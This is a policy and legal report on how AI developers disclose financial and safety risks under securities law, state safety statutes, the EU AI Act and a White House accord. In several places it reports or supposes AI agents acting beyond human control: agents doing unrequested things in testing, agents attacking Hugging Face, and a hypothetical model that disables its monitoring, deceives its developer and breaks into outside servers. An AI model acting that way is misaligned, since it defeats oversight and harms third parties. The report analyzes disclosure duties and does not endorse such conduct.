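A group can also obtain a data center without counting most of its cost as capital expenditure. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture for its largest data center, in Louisiana, keeping 20% and selling 80% to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The venture borrows money to build the site and rents it to Meta. Meta has since used a similar structure in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the combined expected cost of the two sites at $41 billion, of which Meta has committed to invest 20%, or $8.2 billion. Other investors and lenders supply the remaining $33 billion or so, almost a quarter of Meta's capital expenditure guidance for 2026, although construction will take several years.

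Meta has to include the whole venture in its accounts only if it both directs the activities that most affect the venture's results and has a significant share in its gains or losses. Deciding who directs those activities takes judgment when one company develops the site, manages it and is its only tenant.

The length of a lease also affects the liability a company records. Meta's first lease in Louisiana runs for four years, with options to extend. If the rent were $2 billion a year and Meta counted only the first four years, it would record a liability of at most $8 billion when the lease began. A firm twenty-year lease would involve payments of $40 billion. The short lease gives Meta freedom to leave, but Meta promised to compensate the venture if it leaves during the first sixteen years and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount. Meta would most want to leave if demand for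 AI fell, which would probably also reduce the site's value.

Payments will begin in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Even Fitzgerald, who tracks the groups' spending every quarter, did not know whether Meta's reported capital expenditure would include its 20% share.

Alphabet takes on a different kind of hidden obligation by guaranteeing other companies' projects. If the tenant of a guaranteed data center stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead, and it can then take over the lease or find another tenant. These backstops, which also cover power equipment, totaled $98.5 billion at the end of September. That was about $23 billion more than three months earlier, according to Novinky's *Výsledky Alphabet odhalily rizika spojená s investicemi do AI* (2026). The earlier total matches the sum of two items in Alphabet's second-quarter report: $51.4 billion of existing backstops and $24.1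 billion of planned ones whose terms were not final. The later total therefore probably also includes some backstops that Alphabet has agreed to provide but has not yet completed.

Alphabet will owe nothing on most of these guarantees if the tenants pay, so adding the full $98.5 billion to its debt would overstate the burden. But many tenants could fail at the same time if demand for AI weakened. Alphabet also had $130.5 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of September, up from $85.2 billion in June. Its reports include all these amounts, but investors have to find them in separate notes, under different definitions, and capital expenditure includes almost none of them.

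### Risk factors and frontier safety policies

In its 2025 annual report, Alphabet put its main AI warning under a heading about reputation and liability. It listed risks involving harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, copyright, defamation, privacy, cybersecurity and the protection of minors. It added that "unintended consequences" could affect human rights, jobs and other social concerns, and that it might not find every problem in time. It mentioned its "frontier generative AI models" in a separate risk factor about competition.

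Alphabet also said it invests "significant resources to develop, test, and maintain" its products. SpaceX used almost the same words about Grok a few months later. Such shared wording is probably standard legal language, and it gives investors little reason to think one company tests its models better than the other.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which it publishes outside its securities filings, covers far more serious dangers. The 2025 version sets capability levels at which a model could, without extra safeguards, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out major cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale. It also covers models that speed up AI research or resist human control. In its latest responsibility report, Google (2026) presented the framework as a way to manage "more nascent risks posed by frontier AI models".

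The other three groups have similar policies alongside similar legal warnings. Microsoft's annual reports have warned of flawed algorithms, biased data and harmful output, while its 2025 frontier policy covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Amazon's 2025 policy named weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta's 2025 policy went further in one respect by committing the company to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk to an acceptable level.

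That commitment could matter to investors, because stopping work on Muse would waste part of the money Meta is spending. But Item 303 would require Meta to discuss stopping only if it became reasonably likely. A threshold that no model has yet reached may therefore have no clear place in a group's annual report, even if it is central to the group's safety policy.

Alphabet's warnings have become more specific. In July it updated its risk factors on guarantees, access to capital, privacy law and the issue of new shares. According to Rijo, it also warned in its October report that Google's AI agents had sometimes done things during testing that nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed serious incidents with their own agents over the summer, which may have made it harder for Alphabet's lawyers to defend leaving out such a warning. Like Anthropic, Alphabet acknowledged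 that the problem had already occurred, but it would be more useful to know how often it occurred and how much harm it could have done.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders who want more information can ask for a vote. Under SEC Rule 14a-8, an investor who has held shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can generally submit a proposal for the company to print in its proxy statement. SpaceX's 3% requirement is much higher. Most proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even one that wins a majority, although its directors may then face opposition at their next election.

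Four votes from 2024 show what shareholders have asked for and how founders' control affects the result. The last column gives estimated support among the other shareholders at the two groups where founders held most of the votes.

| Company | Request | Board's reply | Share of all votes | Share without the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Report on the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI | Existing policies and reports already covered the subject | About 36% | No controlling founder |
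| Meta | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | Existing policies and reports were sufficient | About 17% | At least 43% |
| Amazon | New board committee on the risks of AI, including to human rights | Existing committees already oversaw these risks | About 10% | No controlling founder |
| Alphabet | Explicit responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | The board and its committees already oversaw AI | About 7% | At least 15% |

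The estimates assume that the founders voted against the proposals. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes, so other shareholders held 39%. The 17% of votes in favor equals about 43% of their votes. The true share was probably higher, because some outside shareholders did not vote. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 51% of the votes.

Apart from the founders, close to half of Meta's shareholders, and perhaps a majority of those who voted, wanted the report on misinformation. By contrast, most of Alphabet's other shareholders rejected the change to the audit committee's charter, so the founders' votes did not decide that outcome. Concern about AI does not follow the usual political divisions among activist shareholders. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, submitted the Microsoft proposal, and Arjuna Capital, which campaigns on social issues,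 submitted the one at Meta.

None of the four proposals concerned biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. Shareholders can argue for a proposal more easily when they can point to a lawsuit or a lost customer, which may explain why proposals have concentrated on data, misinformation and rights. The Alphabet and Amazon proposals could still have helped with catastrophic risks, because they would have made particular directors responsible for AI.

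Founder control also makes it harder for shareholders to resubmit a failed proposal. A company can exclude a proposal on much the same subject as one that recently failed, unless the earlier one won at least 5% of the votes on its first attempt, 15% on its second or 25% on its third. The SEC includes founders' votes in the total, and at Meta, 25% of the total is about 64% of the votes that Zuckerberg does not hold. A proposal he opposes could therefore win a clear majority of outside shareholders' votes three times and still be excluded.

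Some investors get information without a vote. On a call about AI responsibility and energy, Alphabet told investors that it constantly revises its list of AI risks and tests its models with outside experts, including for frontier risks. Executives can go into more detail on such a call than in a risk factor, but they choose the subjects, and shareholders cannot make them return to a question they avoid.

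### Large funds, proxy advisers and the SEC

The success of a shareholder proposal at Microsoft or Amazon depends heavily on the index fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together hold roughly a fifth of most large American companies. They have become reluctant to support proposals on social questions. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard's funds backed none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at US companies, and BlackRock backed about 4% of those it considered worldwide. Both often said that the requests were too prescriptive or that the company already disclosed enough.

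In 2023 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest investors in all four groups, published expectations that boards should understand and oversee their companies' use of AI, and that companies should explain how they develop it and manage its risks. With 1% or 2% of each group's shares, the fund cannot impose these expectations, but other investors can adopt them.

Proxy advisers, which recommend how institutional investors should vote, mostly act after something has gone wrong. Under the policy Glass Lewis adopted for 2025, it may recommend votes against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. This gives boards a reason to prevent expensive failures, but it does little to warn investors beforehand. Glass Lewis also said that in 2027 it would stop issuing one standard set of recommendations and would tailor its advice to each client's views. Proposals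 on AI may then lose the block of votes that a favorable recommendation used to bring.

The SEC has meanwhile made it harder for investors to pressure companies. In February 2025 its staff said that a large fund could lose its right to file a short ownership report if it made its support for directors conditional on a policy change. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the change. A fund manager can still ask Alphabet how it tests Gemini, but takes a legal risk by saying that its vote depends on the answer.

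That same month SEC staff also made it easier to exclude proposals that concern a company's "ordinary business". Under the previous policy, a proposal could avoid exclusion if it raised an issue of broad importance to society. In early 2024, staff had refused to let Apple and Disney exclude proposals on AI. Now staff ask whether the issue is significant for the company itself. AI is significant for these four groups, but a company could argue that a narrower subject, such as how it tests one type of model, is a matter for management.

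In November 2025 SEC staff went further and stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusion until the end of September 2026. A company that wanted to omit a proposal only had to notify the SEC and give its reasons. If it also stated that it had a reasonable legal basis, staff would reply that they did not object, without examining the argument. A month earlier, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested that advisory proposals might not be a proper subject for shareholder votes under Delaware law. An investor could still go to court over the exclusion of an AI proposal, but a lawsuit would cost many times the $2,000 stake that the rule requires.

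## Safety-reporting laws and the White House accord

Shareholders who cannot get a proposal about AI safety onto the ballot can still read the safety documents that state and European laws require. These laws are meant to protect the public, so they apply to OpenAI, a private company, as well as to Anthropic and SpaceX. Developers must explain, for example, how they decide that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, which no item of Regulation S-K mentions. But some of the most sensitive information goes only to officials.

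### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies it as the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047.

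SB 53 covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. MiniMax, which had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, would have had only the lighter duties even if it had trained a model with that much computing.

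The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

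A large developer must publish two kinds of document:

- A *frontier AI framework* explains how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using models internally.
- A *transparency report*, due by the time the company releases a new model, summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

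The company must also follow its framework. It can weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. These requirements give a safety policy more legal force than a description of it in a prospectus. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that only the developer's own staff use, however capable it is. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. SB 53 therefore did not itself require Anthropic to issue a transparency report on Model 2, the internal model it described in August.

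Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but only if these cause death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Only one category requires no actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

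*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Reports of incidents that SB 53 does cover are exempt from California's public records law. The public will get only annual reports with anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027.

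SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who found the same danger while working on another product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

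Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The law may soon change. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In December, lawmakers introduced AI bills, including at least one on independent oversight of frontier developers (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

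### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the act closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have to report safety incidents, file disclosures with the state and publish documents on how they manage risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, large developers have the heaviest duties.

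The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

An office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which already oversees banks and insurers, will evaluate large developers. The department can also write further rules, which could eventually matter more than the text of the act. Lawmakers dropped earlier proposals for outside audits and special whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Employees still have New York's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health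 or safety.

Illinois has enacted a law on the same subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government may try to remove all three state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

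### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, regardless of the developer's revenue. The act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Companies' duties began on August 2, 2025, but they have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

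Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following the code or in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

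Under that chapter, a company sends the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public is therefore entitled to more information in California than in Europe, though the AI Office should receive more than California's regulator.

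The code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The rules cover contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, a much wider group than SB 53 protects.

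The maximum fine for a developer is 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $138 million. A fine in 2027 could exceed $1 billion, because the company's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control in the two-page document:

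- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories are supposed to monitor risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and to prevent their models from breaking into other systems. But the outside auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, which is a narrower task than judging whether a model is safe. A company could pass by reliably running the tests it has chosen, even if those tests miss an important danger.

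The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the White House published a timetable, reproduced in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

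The auditors report their findings to the board committee, and nobody outside the companies is entitled to see them. The accord, which Trump called morally binding, creates no legal duty to publish anything. The plan for safety controls, which companies have promised to "announce", may be the only new document the public sees.

The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argued in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound, because an auditor that helped design a control has a reason to find that it works. Audit methods are also unsettled. Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*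 that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them.

Anthropic has promised more than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that staff from METR, which had already reviewed its risk reports, would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. But it will not publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because details about compute and training, which investors would like to have, are commercially sensitive.

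The requirement for an independent board committee could mean more change at SpaceX than at most of the other companies, because only SpaceX's audit committee has to be independent. To keep its promise, SpaceX would have to make that committee responsible for AI safety or create another independent one.

### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals were pending on December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, so developers would have to tell officials more than they do now.

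Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so in practice they would have to give the regulator evidence about the model first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn about an unreleased model without waiting for the developer to report an incident. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on evaluations without setting binding federal safety standards. Giving evidence to a regulator would not by itself inform investors or the public.

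None of these three would override stronger state laws. But Newsweek describes another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate how AI models are developed. If Congress passed it in that form, it could suspend California's and New York's reporting rules before there is much evidence of how well they work.

### One incident under each set of rules

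Suppose a large listed developer discovers on March 1, 2027, that an unreleased model its engineers use every day has switched off part of its monitoring and broken into a supplier's servers. The attack caused $40 million in damage but hurt nobody. The developer stops using the model and postpones its release from April to September.

The damage is only 4% of California's $1 billion threshold, so the developer must decide whether the model's deception materially increased catastrophic risk. If it did, the developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by March 16. If the developer decides it did not, it need not report the incident, and officials might learn of it only from the next summary of internal risks. New York's definitions are close to California's, so the same judgment probably determines whether the developer must report there by March 4.

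Under the EU code, a signatory would have until March 6 to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but under Commission guidance, safety duties cover a model's whole life, including its development. A developer could therefore dispute whether it had to report this incident.

The $40 million would be immaterial to most companies of this size, but a five-month delay might be material. If the delay is reasonably likely to reduce revenue materially, the developer must discuss that effect in its quarterly report, due by May 10. The SEC's rule on cyber incidents could require an earlier report. Until the news is public, executives who know of a material delay cannot lawfully trade the company's shares.

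| Rules | When the developer must report | Who learns, and by when | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If deception materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, March 16 | Anonymized information in an annual report, probably in January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably the same test | State officials, March 4 | No prompt notice of the individual incident |
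| EU AI Act and code | If the breach is serious and the act covers an unreleased model | AI Office, March 6 | Perhaps a summary when the model reaches the market |
| White House accord | When the internal team or auditor finds a failure of controls | Board committee, no deadline | Nothing required |
| Securities law | If the effect on the business is material and a rule requires disclosure | Investors, May 10 or earlier | The same as investors, possibly without the cause of the delay |

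The public's best chance of learning more is in September. When the developer releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't have to mention the March incident, but if it described the model as easy to control, leaving the incident out could be misleading. The developer doesn't have to publish the report if it never releases the model.

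The developer might also avoid telling anyone outside the company. It could decide in good faith that catastrophic risk had not materially increased, that the EU rules did not apply and that the delay was too short to matter to investors. An unlisted developer would have to disclose even less, because it files no quarterly reports.

### Safety reports as evidence for investors

Investors read safety reports as well as SEC filings, and Rule 10b-5 can cover a false statement in either. SB 53 does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under other laws, so it does not block claims under Rule 10b-5.

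Suppose a listed developer says in its framework that outside experts test every model before staff use it widely, but it skips the test for one model. California could seek up to $1 million for that violation, while shareholders could seek thousands of times more. If a false statement like this had inflated Anthropic's share price by $9, about a tenth of its closing price on November 20, buyers of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering would have overpaid by about $10 billion. They would still have to prove intent or recklessness, and many might not qualify for damages.

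SB 53 and Rule 10b-5 also treat honest mistakes differently. SB 53 excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely but carelessly overstated its safeguards could owe California a penalty and still defeat a Rule 10b-5 lawsuit, because the plaintiff in that suit must show at least recklessness.

Confidential reports can help investors too, because they record what the company knew and when. If the developer in the example told California on March 16 that its model's deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, it would struggle to defend a warning in May that its models "could" one day deceive it. The exemption from public records law prevents journalists from obtaining the report through a records request, but it does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the company to produce its copy.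 SB 53 also requires large developers to share employees' anonymous safety complaints with officers and directors every quarter, which makes it harder for those officers and directors to claim they were not told.

Investors usually cannot demand internal documents until a judge has allowed their case to proceed, so they first need enough evidence from elsewhere. Published frameworks and transparency reports can provide some of it. A company that redacts one of these documents must keep the full text for five years, which is also the outer time limit for most Rule 10b-5 lawsuits.

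SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies beyond the documents the law requires, so it appears to cover what Anthropic wrote about that risk in its prospectus. California's attorney general could act on a false statement there even if the share price never moved and investors had no loss to recover.

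## When investors can sue over what an AI company said

To win under Rule 10b-5, investors, unlike California's attorney general, must show both a loss and that the defendant was at least reckless. Judges usually test the complaint first, assuming the alleged facts are true. Most of the rulings below are therefore about whether a case may go ahead, not whether the company deceived anyone.

### Warnings about things that had already happened

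In early 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data to outside developers since 2015. Google kept only two weeks of access logs, so it could not tell how many developers had misused the data. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. According to the complaint, Pichai and Larry Page, then chief executive of Alphabet, decided not to disclose the flaw.

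Alphabet had already told investors that privacy problems "could" damage its business. In its next two quarterly reports, it said its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell about $76 over three days.

In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a Rhode Island pension fund's suit against Alphabet to proceed. Judge Ikuta wrote for the court that a warning that mentions only future dangers can lead a reasonable investor to believe that none has yet occurred. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the Google security flaw at issue before filing its reports. Ikuta answered that the repair could not undo three years of exposure of user data at a company whose business depends on trust, and that Google's inability to measure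 the damage pointed to wider weaknesses in its security. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

The court also dismissed the claims over ten other statements by Alphabet and its executives. Judges rarely let investors sue over vague optimism or aspirations, because investors know to discount them. SpaceX's statement that it devotes "significant resources" to testing its AI would therefore be hard to challenge. Investors could much more easily challenge a claim that outside experts had tested every model, because that is a matter of fact.

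The Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to Facebook. An academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had used a personality quiz to collect data on more than thirty million users, most of whom had not consented, and the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data. Facebook employees raised concerns about the firm in September 2015. Facebook still told investors in February 2017 that improper access to user data "could" harm its business. When the full story became public in March 2018, Facebook lost more than $100 billion in market value within a week.

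In *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), Judge McKeown held that investors had adequately alleged that Facebook misled them by presenting a risk as purely hypothetical when it had already occurred, even though Facebook did not yet know how badly its reputation would suffer. But the court rejected a claim over a spokesperson's statement that Facebook's investigation had found no wrongdoing, because the investors had shown only that the spokesperson should have known it was false, which is not fraud.

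Judge Bumatay dissented on the risk factors in the Ninth Circuit's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), reasoning that a warning about future harm did not amount to saying that no breach had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case and heard argument, then dismissed it without a decision, so appeals courts can continue to disagree. The Ninth Circuit's view matters most for AI because that circuit covers California and Washington, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters.

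The case also shows how slow private enforcement can be. On February 27, 2026, almost eight years after the first complaint, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was still deciding which claims could proceed (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). Facebook argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge disagreed because these filings are meant to inform the market, and let part of the risk-factor claim continue. The SEC had moved much faster. *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021) cites its 2019 action against Facebook over its risk-factor warnings, which Facebook settled for $100 million.

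### When a company says nothing

A company that gives investors a misleading warning can be worse off than one that gives no warning. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a type of fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule with investors. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined. Its shares fell 41%.

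An investor, Moab Partners, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to discuss the rule, and that its silence was therefore fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits leaving out facts needed to keep "statements made" from misleading, so an investor must first identify a statement. Congress did make silence a ground for liability in Section 11, and the Court took the difference in wording as deliberate.

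### One sentence, before and after an incident

Suppose a developer writes in its February annual report that "our models could act outside our controls." In March, a model breaks out of a test environment and copies a customer's data. The developer fixes the fault, tells nobody else, and files a quarterly report in May. In the table, the incident is assumed to be material.

| What the developer writes | Likely position under Rule 10b-5 |
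|---|---|
| The February sentence, before the incident | Accurate. The later incident does not make it false |
| The same sentence in May, or "no material changes" to the risk factors | Misleading in the Ninth Circuit if executives knew, even though the developer fixed the fault |
| The same sentence in May, when only a few engineers know | Misleading, but investors would struggle to prove intent or recklessness |
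| Nothing about control of its models in May | Probably no claim by investors, though the SEC could act if a rule required disclosure |
| "Our models have acted outside our controls and could do so again" | Much safer, but possibly a half-truth if the developer leaves out the stolen data |

If the May sentence appeared in a prospectus instead, buyers could sue under Section 11 without proving that anyone at the company knew.

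Investors would also have to show that the company had warned about the kind of event that occurred. In the Facebook case, the court dismissed claims over general warnings about security breaches, because Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data in another way. If a model escaped one barrier but the next one stopped it, an AI developer could similarly argue that its controls had worked. Models regularly misbehave in safety tests, often because researchers are trying to make them, and a court would probably not treat every such result as the warning coming true.

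Anthropic avoided much of this problem by saying that past incidents had already happened. Developers that investigate less are protected in another way, because executives who never learn of an incident are harder to accuse of fraud. That protection is limited because courts count extreme carelessness about an obvious danger as recklessness, and in the Alphabet case Google's poor logs counted against the company.

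### Exaggerated claims about AI

Regulators have had more success with companies that overstated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, once listed on Nasdaq, had misled investors by saying its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for human order-takers, when most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor finances. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that contract workers completed purchases that Nate attributed to AI.

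Private investors have also won some early rulings. In 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let shareholders of the lender Upstart sue over specific claims about how well its AI model adapted to economic conditions, but not over vaguer praise. In 2025 a judge in New York allowed buyers in an offering by GigaCloud, an online marketplace for large goods, to sue over its statements about using AI in logistics.

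These cases depended on facts that someone could check, such as how many orders a person had handled. A claim that a frontier model is under control is harder to disprove, because experts disagree about how to measure control and the developer holds most of the evidence. Investors would have a better chance of winning if they challenged a narrower claim, such as a statement that monitors record everything an agent does.

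### The suits of 2026

The main lawsuits over frontier developers' safety claims in 2026, including California's case against OpenAI, have relied on consumer protection and unfair competition law. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, alleging that Grok let people create sexual deepfakes, including of children, and that the company had falsely marketed Grok and X as generally safe (The News International's *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures*, 2026). The same month, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI agents acted outside human control. They are asking a California court to order changes in the companies' conduct (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

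None of these plaintiffs has to show that a share price fell. But if their cases make internal documents public, shareholders could use those documents to show what executives knew when they wrote their risk factors.

The closest investor cases on compute are against suppliers. In January 2026 bondholders sued Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI. They alleged that Oracle had said it "may" need to borrow more when it already planned to, and that it sought another $38 billion within weeks of selling $18 billion of bonds. CoreWeave's shareholders sued the same month, alleging that the company had overstated its ability to meet customer demand for capacity and understated the risk of construction delays. Investors could similarly scrutinize Anthropic's statements about its suppliers if late data centers disrupted its growth.

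### Directors' duty to monitor central risks

Shareholders can also sue directors for supervising a company badly, regardless of what it told investors. They bring this kind of suit, called a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, so any money recovered normally goes to the company. Under the Delaware case *Caremark* (1996) and later rulings, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to have central risks reported to the board or if they knowingly ignore warnings they receive.

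Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, did not regularly discuss the subject, and treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing, so the victims' families received none of it. Facebook's privacy failures led to a similar case, which Meta's current and former directors and officers settled for $190 million in 2025.

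A frontier developer's board that never received reports on whether the company's models were under control would look much like Boeing's. But the duty is easy to satisfy, because judges ask whether directors made an honest effort to stay informed rather than whether they made good decisions. A board that read a risk report, questioned management and approved a model that later caused a disaster would probably not be liable.

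Delaware judges are also reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk when the company has broken no law. In 2022, a judge dismissed a shareholder lawsuit against the board of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The directors had paid little attention to cybersecurity, but the shareholders had not shown that the company broke the law or that the directors acted in bad faith.

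California's SB 53 could make that defense harder for AI companies to use. A large developer that ignores its own published safety framework now breaks the law, and directors who knowingly let it do so could face claims for far more than the statute's $1 million penalty.

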